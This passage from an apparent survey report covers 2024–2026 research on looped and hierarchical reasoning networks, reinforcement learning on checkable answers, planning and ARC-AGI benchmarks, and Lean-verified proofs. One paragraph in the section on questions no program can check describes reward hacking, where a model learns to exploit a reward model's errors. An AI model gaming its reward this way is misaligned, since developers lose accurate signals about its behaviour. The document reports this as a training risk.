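ARC Prize, the organization behind the puzzles, ran HRM on a hidden set of tasks and then changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which is lower than on the public tasks but high enough to show that HRM had not simply overfitted to the public ones. HRM scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress.

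The table summarizes the main experiments on the public tasks.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size replaces the two modules | Score within about 5 points of HRM's |
| Two rounds of the outer loop instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Eight rounds instead of one | Score doubles |
| Training only on the evaluation puzzles, without 560 others | 31% instead of 41% |
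| 300 altered versions of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |

The two-speed design, which gave the model its name, therefore contributed little. HRM also used more computation than the transformer that replaced it, which may explain part of the small difference. The outer loop mattered far more, mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single round, even when both had only one round to answer.

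Data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples) was also important. The researchers rotated and flipped the grids and swapped their colours so that the model would learn the rule instead of the particular shapes. Thirty altered versions per puzzle were enough to come within 4% of the best result.

The best evidence about HRM's internal logical structure is how it received the puzzles. At test time it was given a new grid and a label identifying the puzzle, but not the example pairs. It had learned what each label meant by training on that puzzle's example pairs. This was within the rules because the test answers stayed hidden, but it meant HRM could not attempt a new puzzle without further training. ARC Prize compares the process to writing a small program for each puzzle into the network's weights. A network with internal logical structure would instead have a general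 mechanism for working out a puzzle's rule from its examples.

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites two other studies, including Jolicoeur-Martineau's, that also found that the split into two modules was not the main reason for HRM's success.

### A smaller network that did better

Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, replaced both modules with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). In this simpler account, the slow module's state is a draft answer and the fast module's state is a set of working notes. TRM updates the notes six times, using the question, the draft and the existing notes, and then updates the draft. It does this three times per round, for up to 16 rounds.

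| | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27 million | 5 to 7 million |
| Hard Sudoku | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Mazes | 74.5% | 85.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0% | 7.8% |

TRM won first place among the papers in that year's competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). It beat several much larger language models on ARC-AGI, but Grok 4 had already scored much higher, with 66.7% on the first version of the benchmark and 16.0% on the second.

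Most of the improvement on Sudoku came from a change in training. HRM adjusted its weights using only the last step of each module, to save memory. TRM used a complete cycle of updates, and its score fell from 87.4% to 56.5% without this change. Using separate networks for the notes and the draft lowered the score to 82.4%, and using four layers with fewer repetitions lowered it to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit such small datasets, but has no theory of why repetition works so much better than a bigger network.

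The table also combines results from two versions of TRM. The version that scored 87.4% on Sudoku has no attention mechanism and solved none of the mazes. The version with attention solved the mazes but scored only 74.7% on Sudoku. Someone who chooses a different network for each kind of puzzle is supplying some of the structure by hand.

*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites many successors. Some are trained so that the states in which the loop settles correspond to correct solutions, which is close to the idea behind energy-based models. Settling does not seem to be essential, though. When Jolicoeur-Martineau made TRM repeat its updates until the state stopped changing, training slowed and results got worse.

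Having few parameters also doesn't proportionally reduce the computation these models need to run. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that sharing weights saves parameters but leaves most of the sequential computation in place. On ARC-AGI, the system also has to solve many altered versions of each puzzle and choose an answer by vote.

### From puzzles to language

*CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) notes that the original HRM could not produce open-ended text. HRM still helped inspire a forecast that a new design would match GPT-4's language abilities within six months. Sapient released a language version in May 2026. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on 40 billion distinct tokens for about $1,500. It performed about as well as open models with two to seven billion parameters, whose training used roughly 100 to 400 times as much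 computation.

They also trained the model only on pairs of instructions and responses, and only to predict the responses. They let every word of an instruction draw on the words after it as well as those before it. The next table adds these changes one at a time, with the same amount of computation in every row. MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

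| Version | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, predicting all the text | 40.6% | 48.4% |
| Predicting only the responses | 47.7% | 69.8% |
| Reading instructions in both directions | 53.2% | 75.1% |
| HRM instead of the transformer | 60.7% | 84.5% |

The new architecture accounts for about 8 of the 20 points gained on MMLU and 9 of the 36 gained on GSM8K. As with ARC-AGI, training contributed more than the architecture, but here the architecture made a clear difference. Separating the model into two modules may also matter more for language than for puzzles, since a version that shared one set of weights, as TRM does, became unstable at a billion parameters.

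HRM-Text is not yet a general-purpose model. *Mimir* (Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored zero on HumanEval, a programming test, and that its training data consisted mostly of multiple-choice tasks. Several of the benchmarks have the same format, so the scores may exaggerate its general ability.

Their own model, Mimir, has the same architecture, with 1.78 billion parameters, and was trained on broader data. Its latest version scored 73.2% on HumanEval and averaged 77.8% on seven English tests, slightly above the 77.1% of Qwen 3.5 9B, an ordinary open model about five times Mimir's size. Qwen was still well ahead on MMLU, 79.5% to 67.4%, which suggests that a small network can store less knowledge however often it reuses its layers.

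Schneider-Kamp and colleagues then varied the number of passes in the finished model. Changing how often the fast module ran worsened the results only gradually, but changing the number of slow updates broke the model. Users therefore can't simply run Mimir for longer on a harder problem, although being able to do so is one of the main attractions of looping.

### Putting the logic in with LoGIST

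HRM and its successors have to learn any rules of logic from examples, while neurosymbolic systems have some of the rules built in. In the arrangement described earlier, a language model translates a question into formulas and a solver works out the answer. LoGIST, released in October 2026, instead passes the logical structure back to the language model, which then answers the question.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, represent each problem as a decision diagram, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. For the formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ x₃, which means "x₁ or x₂, and also x₃", the first question is whether x₁ is true. If it is, the next question is whether x₃ is true. If not, the next question is whether x₂ is true. Yes leads to the question about x₃, and No leads to "false". At x₃, Yes leads to "true" and No to "false". A program merges identical parts of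 the chart and removes questions that don't affect the result.

If the questions always come in the same order, logically equivalent formulas produce the same diagram. For example, "if it is raining, the ground is wet" and "either it isn't raining or the ground is wet" have identical diagrams. This step should produce consistency, and it rests on a mathematical proof, unlike the behavior a network learns in training.

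A small network then turns the diagram into a list of numbers. It is trained to produce similar numbers for diagrams with the same shape, whatever facts they concern. Extra attention layers let the language model use these numbers while it reasons, and slow it down by only about 2%.

The researchers trained their models only on problems with if-then rules, then tested them on equivalent versions that used forms absent from the training data, such as double negations. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on a mixture of rewrites, and its accuracy. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods, used here to reward the model for a correct final answer.

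| Training method | Contradictions, without → with LoGIST | Accuracy, without → with LoGIST |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | 19.0% → 15.8% | 63.5% → 65.1% |
| PPO | 30.6% → 13.9% | 61.8% → 64.2% |
| GRPO | 37.1% → 16.6% | 62.7% → 66.8% |

LoGIST more than halved the contradictions after reinforcement learning, but accuracy rose by only two to four points, so many of the newly consistent answers must be wrong. With GRPO, accuracy also rose from 62.1% to 65.0% on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by human experts.

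This comes close to the experiment suggested earlier, which leaves some kinds of rewording out of the training data. However, the program that builds the diagrams does much of the generalizing by turning an unfamiliar phrasing into a familiar diagram before the language model starts to reason.

The learned encoding still matters. When Liu and colleagues wrote the diagram out as text in the prompt, contradictions rose from 19.0% to 21.3%. They also found that adding a reasoning step changed the encoding in nearly the same direction across different problems. The average alignment was 0.91, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.36 for the language model's own internal states. The encoder, at least, represents an added step in much the same way whatever the problem is about.

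LoGIST needs a formal version of every problem. When Llama translated the problems itself, 74% of its translations had the right structure, and accuracy on the mixed rewrites was 65.6%, about one percentage point lower than with perfect translations. More complicated text would probably be harder to translate. Decision diagrams can also grow exponentially with the number of facts, and then the limits on exhaustive search apply again.

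A more basic objection is that a conventional program could read the right answer from a correct diagram and never contradict itself. On these problems, LoGIST makes a language model better at a task that existing software can do perfectly. It would be more useful for questions that combine formal logic with judgments that are hard to express in it, but the experiments tested only formal reasoning, in models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

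### Why no alternative has caught up

As of early December 2026, no publicly described system based on these ideas matches the leading transformers on general tasks. The leading companies disclose little about how they build their models, so some of those models could already use loops without outsiders knowing.

Some researchers think the ideas do not scale. Many designs do well on small problems and then fail on large ones, and a network trained only on Sudoku needs none of the knowledge that a language model needs. Sceptics of HRM also argued that if the design had led easily to a strong language model, its inventors would have published one. The instability of the TRM-style model at a billion parameters supports the doubts about scaling, as does the finding that an extra pass helps much less than new layers do.

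Others think nobody has paid to test a new architecture at large scale. Larger transformers keep bringing good returns, so a company has little reason to risk an expensive training run on an unproven design. Public experiments are certainly small. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) covers models with 70 million to a billion parameters, and Mimir's first version trained on eight chips for just under three weeks. Wang and colleagues leave larger versions of HRM-Text to future work.

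HRM-Text and Mimir show that the design can handle language, which was in doubt in 2025, but not how its advantage changes with size. The first explanation would be more likely if HRM's lead over a transformer trained with the same computation shrank steadily as both grew, and lack of investment would be more likely if the lead held. Schwethelm and colleagues made a similar comparison for simple loops over a roughly 50-fold range of training computation, and ordinary layers did better. But they measured text prediction, and looping has sometimes improved mathematical reasoning while making prediction worse.

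Consistency would need a separate test even if one of these models scaled. The results for looped networks, HRM and TRM concern accuracy, and GPT-5.4-mini's results on CRTBench showed that an accurate model can still contradict itself. HRM-Text and Mimir are free to download, so anyone could run them on the same questions and compare them with ordinary transformers of similar accuracy.

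## What did training on checkable answers change?

While looped and hierarchical networks stayed small, the leading companies changed how they train ordinary language models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a method that rewards a model when an automatic check finds its answer correct. OpenAI disclosed few details, but four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a much fuller account of its own model's training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

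### Sample, check, reward, adjust

Training on ordinary text rewards a model for matching the text exactly. In an example from Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, if the text reads "2+2=4", the model gets no more credit for "Two and two make four" than for "2+2=5". Reinforcement learning rewards a correct result regardless of its wording.

DeepSeek started with a model that had already learned from a large body of text, and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. Each round of training used 32 questions with checkable answers and had four steps:

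1. The model writes 16 solutions to each question. Its choice of tokens is partly random, so the solutions differ.
2. A program checks every solution, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running code on test cases.
3. Correct solutions earn a reward, and the algorithm calculates how much better or worse each solution did than the rest of its group.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that the tokens of better solutions become more likely and those of worse solutions less likely.

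The score in the third step is called the advantage. For solution i with reward rᵢ, it is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, and a correct solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary, is 0.433. Each correct solution gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

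| Correct solutions out of 16 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

A rare success on a hard question therefore has a large effect, as does a rare mistake on an easy one. If all 16 solutions are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing about correctness from the question. The method works only on problems the model can already solve some of the time.

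DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these rounds, or about 5.3 million solutions. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%.

A solution that reaches the right answer through a mistake still earns the full reward, and because every token in the solution gets the same advantage, the mistake becomes more likely too. The reward for one question also doesn't depend on the model's answers to others. If a model answers a question correctly and its contrapositive wrongly, it earns one reward and misses the other, just as it would with two unrelated questions. This training can make a model more consistent by making it more accurate, but it doesn't penalize contradictions themselves.

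### Why checking and backtracking appear

Imitation is a poor way to learn how to recover from mistakes. Understanding AI describes how Stéphane Ross, a graduate student, trained a neural network to play a racing game by copying his driving. Ross rarely left the track, so the network had no examples of how to get back onto it, and its small errors grew until it crashed. A language model that learns from polished solutions has the same problem. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, which include mistakes, and is rewarded for recovering from them.

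Some invented numbers show how a habit of checking could spread. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 60% of its solutions. In 10% of solutions it happens to write "wait" and check its work, which repairs half of the mistakes in those solutions. Solutions with a check are right 70% of the time, and the others 40%. Checks appear in 10% of all solutions but in about 16% of the correct ones, so rewarding correct solutions makes checks more common. The next round of training starts with a higher share of checks, and the effect repeats.

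*DeepSeek-R1* reports something close to this. The researchers prompted the model to reason before answering but did not specify how. During training, its solutions grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. In one solution, an intermediate version of the model squared an equation twice, stopped, and went back to the beginning to check each step. Accuracy and solution length also jumped after round 8,200, but this was because the researchers had doubled the maximum length.

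Training can make a habit more common only if the model already shows it occasionally. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) gave two models of similar size the same training on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B only 30%. To explain the difference, the study counted how often each model checked its work, backtracked, set itself subgoals and worked backwards from the target.

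*OMEGA* (Dziri, 2025) describes an experiment that provides stronger evidence that the training partly brings out existing habits. Researchers gave Qwen models random or incorrect rewards, and accuracy still rose by more than 10 percentage points. Such rewards contain no information about how to reason, so the models must have had the ability already.

### Blocksworld before and after o1

Blocksworld is a planning problem in which a solver rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time, to reach a given arrangement. Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with unrelated words in place of the usual names. A solver with internal logical structure should do equally well on both.

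In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested o1-preview within a week of its release. They used 600 problems, each with three to five blocks, that they had been giving to language models since 2022.

| Version | Best earlier model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| New version with random strings as names | 0% | 37.3% |

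The improvement on the obfuscated versions matters most here. The best earlier models solved more than half of the ordinary problems, but earlier models solved almost none once the familiar words were replaced. o1-preview often solved the obfuscated problems, though it still scored 45 points lower on them than on the ordinary ones. Its results were similar on a second type of problem, about moving packages by truck and plane, for which *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports 94% with ordinary names and 52% with obfuscated ones.

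o1-preview also did worse on larger problems. Its accuracy fell to 23.6% on 110 Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 moves. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each, at almost no cost, while o1-preview cost about $42 per hundred problems.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, extended this comparison to early 2026 with much harder problems. They wrote 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and gave the models no outside tools. A program called VAL checked every plan. The table shows how many tasks each system solved.

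| System | Ordinary names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, beat the best planner on problems with ordinary names and almost matched it on problems with random ones. The planner treats names as arbitrary labels, so changing them doesn't hurt its performance, and the change hurts Gemini's only slightly.

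Recognition explains little of Gemini's success on the disguised problems. In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified four of the eight kinds from their structure, for example by noticing that a puzzle about pushing things around a grid must be Sokoban. It never identified the other four, yet it solved 134 tasks of those kinds when they were disguised, compared with 141 when they were not. The disguise also reduced its total by seven on the kinds it recognized.

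These totals still don't measure consistency, which would require comparing the two versions of each task. On a transport problem, Gemini solved 30 tasks with ordinary names and 34 with random ones, so it failed at least four tasks with ordinary names that it solved with random ones. It also wrote far more reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

### ARC-AGI from 2024 to 2026

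o1's results in ARC Prize's first tests were less impressive than its Blocksworld results. *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o1-preview scored 21.2% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not reason at length before answering, scored 21%. The 400 puzzles took o1-preview 70 hours and each of the other two models half an hour.

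ARC Prize concluded that OpenAI had moved from a model that would "memorize the answers" to one that would "memorize the reasoning". On this view, training gives the model a large stock of reasoning patterns, so it does well on problems that fit one of them and badly on problems that need a new one.

Scores on the harder ARC-AGI-2 stayed low for another year, then rose quickly. In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%, and the winner of the annual contest, which limits computing power, scored 24%. The contest's 2026 winner scored 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November 2026, according to an ARC Prize result quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026).

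*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading contest entry that works very differently from HRM and TRM, which had to train on each puzzle's examples. Several copies of an open language model each write a program for the puzzle's rule and test it on the example grids, and another step inspects and revises the results. The test is a partial check, since a program that fails to reproduce the grids must be wrong. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many design and training choices together.

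ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. By the end of November, scores depended mostly on the test setup.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
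|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses the developer's own software, which for OpenAI's models keeps the hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had argued for this change in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level under the standard setup, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with both settings on.

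At low effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% in the standard setup and 98.0% in the adapted one. Both setups use the same weights, so the gap can't come from a difference in the network's ability to make inferences. This resembles the earlier finding that models draw more conclusions correctly when a tester repeats the premises. However, the standard setup provides everything a player needs to solve each game, so a model that fails there has failed to record what it will need later, which is also part of reasoning.

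ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* examines the model's notes. GPT-6 Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game and used it to record its plans and the rules it had worked out. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" is an ordered plan for moving two coloured mechanisms. In the adapted setup, the model used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

These notes are the clearest sign so far that a model can build a logical representation of something unfamiliar. But the structure is in the text, and the notes can't show whether the network has matching structure inside it. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which makes them easier to describe in symbols than most real situations.

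### Puzzles with interlocking rules

Pencil puzzles such as Sudoku test consistency within a single answer. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on 300 puzzles of 20 kinds. GPT-5.2 solved 0.3% of them without written reasoning and 27.0% at its highest effort, with steady gains in between. On ordinary Sudoku and many other kinds, no model solved more than a third of the puzzles by any method.

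In a second test, models could make one move at a time and ask a program whether the board broke a rule and, if so, which one and where. On the 84 puzzles that GPT-5.2 attempted both ways, its success rate rose from 20.2% to 56.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning gained much less, from 28.6% to 33.3%. GPT-5.2's large gain means it could often fix errors once it knew about them, so much of its difficulty was in finding them.

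In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) investigated which errors cause models to fail on puzzles about properties of the whole board, such as whether a line forms a single closed loop. The best of nine models, GPT-5-mini, solved 71% of the easy puzzles and 24% of the hard ones. The researchers then took correct partial solutions, inserted one type of error, and asked a model to continue.

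Committing too early to a wrong path lowered accuracy by about 11 points. Making a move that broke a rule lowered it by about the same amount, although such moves appeared in only 2% to 7% of solutions. Repeating the same reasoning was among the most common patterns in the models' text but did no measurable harm. Counting visible errors is therefore a poor way to find out what makes a model fail.

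A tool that reported the state of the board as a list of facts, such as how many connections each point still needed, raised accuracy on one kind of hard puzzle by 10%. Telling the models to plan and backtrack didn't help, and redrawing the current board as text made the results worse. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the models mainly have trouble reading the constraints off the grid, and less trouble reasoning about them. If so, low scores on grid puzzles underestimate how well models apply rules to facts they have in usable form.

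Both benchmarks date from early 2026 and cover models that their developers have since replaced. ARC-AGI scores rose over the same year, which is a reason to expect newer models to score higher on these benchmarks too.

### How far the skill transfers

Training on mathematics and code could teach a general ability to reason or methods for particular kinds of problem. To distinguish these possibilities, Dziri and colleagues at the research institute Ai2 used DeepSeek's group-relative method to train models with 7 billion parameters on sets of 1,000 problems, then tested three kinds of transfer.

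Accuracy rose by 38 points on average on problems like those in training, and by 19 points on somewhat harder problems of the same kind. The gains shrank as difficulty increased, and training on levels one to four hardly helped on level five.

The second kind of transfer was combining skills learned separately. The models learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and to solve polynomial equations, but their performance dropped sharply when a problem required finding the divisor and then using it in an equation. This looks similar to the results for invented facts, which models could recall one by one but not combine.

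In the third test, the familiar method no longer worked, so the model had to find a different one, such as a clever way of counting instead of listing every case. Accuracy stayed near zero even after training. Dziri concluded that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens patterns a model already has.

That conclusion fits the experiment with random rewards, but it rests on small models and small training sets from 2025. It does not describe what leading systems can do now. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. The model had no existing proof to copy, so it must at least have combined known methods in a new way. It is still uncertain how much of this ability comes from reinforcement learning and how much from larger models, better data and longer searches.

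Results like these concern final answers, but Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) looked at the reasoning itself by turning a model's written text into a graph. Each point in the graph is a claim, such as "the cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9", and arrows lead from premises to the claims that follow from them. A program checks the claims against the puzzle's rules and solution.

They measured how focused the reasoning is with the formula

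η = (log V − H) / (log V − log C)

where V is the number of claims in the graph, C is the number needed to state the solution, and H measures how widely the flow of inference spreads over the claims. Suppose that a text contains 100 claims and the solution needs 10. If the reasoning spreads evenly over all 100, H equals log 100 and η is 0. If it concentrates evenly on 10, H equals log 10 and η is 1.

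Longer reasoning was not more focused; the correlation between η and the number of tokens was only −0.05. Extra tokens went mostly into checking, not into a longer chain of inferences leading to the solution. On one kind of puzzle, failed attempts were less than half as focused as successful ones, and their first mistake came earlier.

One model solved the same puzzle twice, once directly and once through many unnecessary claims. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning behind it. A person might also solve a puzzle both ways, and both routes can use valid rules.

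The graphs come only from open models, because other companies hide their models' full reasoning. They are also imperfect, because a language model identified the inferences. When the researchers inspected 200 of them by hand, 75.5% were entirely correct.

The models still failed most of the hardest puzzles, even when they reasoned at greater length. GPT-5 solved 83.8% of the trivial ones and 5.7% of those that are hard for people, although it wrote nearly five times as much. A model checks its work with the same network that made the mistakes, and checking can make an answer worse. In about 38% of DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses in the *OMEGA* tests, the model had found the right answer and then abandoned it.

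### Checking the finished result

An independent program can check a model's answers after training as well as during it. Valmeekam and colleagues recommend a loop in which a language model proposes plans and a sound verifier, one that never accepts a wrong answer, checks them. Everything the loop returns is therefore correct, however unreliable the model is. The model's mistakes only make the loop take longer. If one attempt in a thousand is valid, the loop needs a thousand attempts on average.

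The loop may also return nothing, which does not prove that a problem has no solution, however many plans the verifier has rejected. Valmeekam and colleagues altered 100 Blocksworld problems to make them impossible. o1-preview recognized only 27 as unsolvable and produced full plans for 54. A verifier would have rejected all 54 plans, but those rejections would not have shown that the problems were unsolvable.

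In mathematics, the verifier can be a proof checker such as Lean. Its kernel, a small central program, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. Given a proof that every bird has wings and a proof that Maggie is a bird, the kernel accepts the combination as a proof that Maggie has wings. It would do the same with prime numbers or invented words, so Lean has by design the property that researchers are looking for in language models.

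The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much this can achieve. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. It says that every point where the function equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of exactly ½. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean.

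Nobody had to read the proof to verify it. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports further computer checks, which also confirmed a shorter version of 76,000 lines.

People still had to check that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions. If the definition of the zeta function had contained an error, Lean would have certified a theorem about a different function. But the statement and its definitions are far shorter than the proof, and mathematicians can examine them directly.

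The guarantee does not depend on Claude's consistency. Claude could have contradicted itself thousands of times during the search, and Lean would have rejected every invalid step that resulted. None of the ideas came from Lean, and random guessing would never have produced this proof. The proof is therefore very strong evidence that Claude can find deep arguments, though not that it gives compatible answers to reworded questions.

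### Questions that no program can check

Lean can check a claim only when someone has written it in Lean's language, and most everyday questions have no agreed formal version. "Birds fly", for example, can mean that every bird flies or that most do, and a proof checker can't determine which meaning is intended. Whether a contract is fair or two speeches contradict each other depends on many such choices about meaning.

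Even when a question has a formal version, the proof checker doesn't test whether the premises are true, so it will accept a valid proof from false premises. Mathematical proofs start from axioms that mathematicians already accept, but a medical question needs premises about a particular patient, which have to be established by evidence.

Translating a question into a formal statement adds another source of error. Mathematicians could check whether one formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis, but a system that answers everyday questions would need a new translation for each one. In the LoGIST experiments, Llama often got such translations wrong, even for short logic problems.

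The same boundary limits training. To make its model more helpful and less harmful, DeepSeek had to use reward models, networks that learn to predict which responses people prefer or consider safe. A model can learn to exploit a reward model's errors, which is called reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, because of this risk, the company used no reward models for reasoning tasks and added preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Early results for o1 fit this pattern. Understanding AI found it dramatically better at mathematics and science but not noticeably better than other leading models at reasoning about language.

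A program can sometimes check whether a model's answers are consistent even when it can't check whether they are true. For example, it can detect that a model answered Yes to both "Is this contract fair?" and "Is this contract unfair?" without determining which answer is right. Developers could reward consistent answers to such questions directly, which DeepSeek's published method does not do. They would have to reward accuracy too, since a model can be consistently wrong.

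## Do gains in reasoning come suddenly?

When o1-preview came out in September 2024, it solved about half of the disguised planning problems in Mystery Blocksworld, a test that earlier models had almost all failed. Results like this lead people to expect more leaps, but a leap can mean several things. A sudden invention is a new idea that works, such as an architecture or a training method. A sudden gain on one test is a score that rises much faster than before, as o1-preview's did on Mystery Blocksworld. A sudden gain in general ability appears on many unrelated tests at once.

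A technical breakthrough can come years before a successful product. Researchers invented the transformer in 2017, but ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product to use it, came five years later. Scott Alexander's May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, attributes most of that delay to the work of building larger models.

### Measuring a jump in years

The size of a jump depends on what would have happened without it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of technological history that the research group updated until 2020, extends the earlier trend and counts how many years early a new result arrived:

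discontinuity = (new value − last value) / earlier gain per year − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the same calculation uses logarithms.

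AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if the new value is clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events in the 38 trends it examined met both conditions, including these:

| Event | Measure | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
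| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 years |

Large, sudden jumps in progress are rare. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, calculated that a trend had about one chance in a thousand per year of a large, robust discontinuity, and that these jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

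Neither of the two AI trends in the study included a sudden jump of ten or more years' progress. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend covered just two earlier years. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a 2008 result stands out for being four years ahead of the trend.

Narrow measures jump more often than broad ones. The 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The first transatlantic telegraph carried short messages much faster than a ship, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

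The size of a jump also depends on the curve that researchers draw through the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any before it, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But ship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, and it was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

Some jumps happen because a technology improves gradually until it can do a task it previously couldn't. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it could not cross an ocean. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, and by the time one could make the crossing in 1919, it was about four times as fast as a liner.

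Grace also found that discontinuities often come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change of pace, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the new ceramics and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

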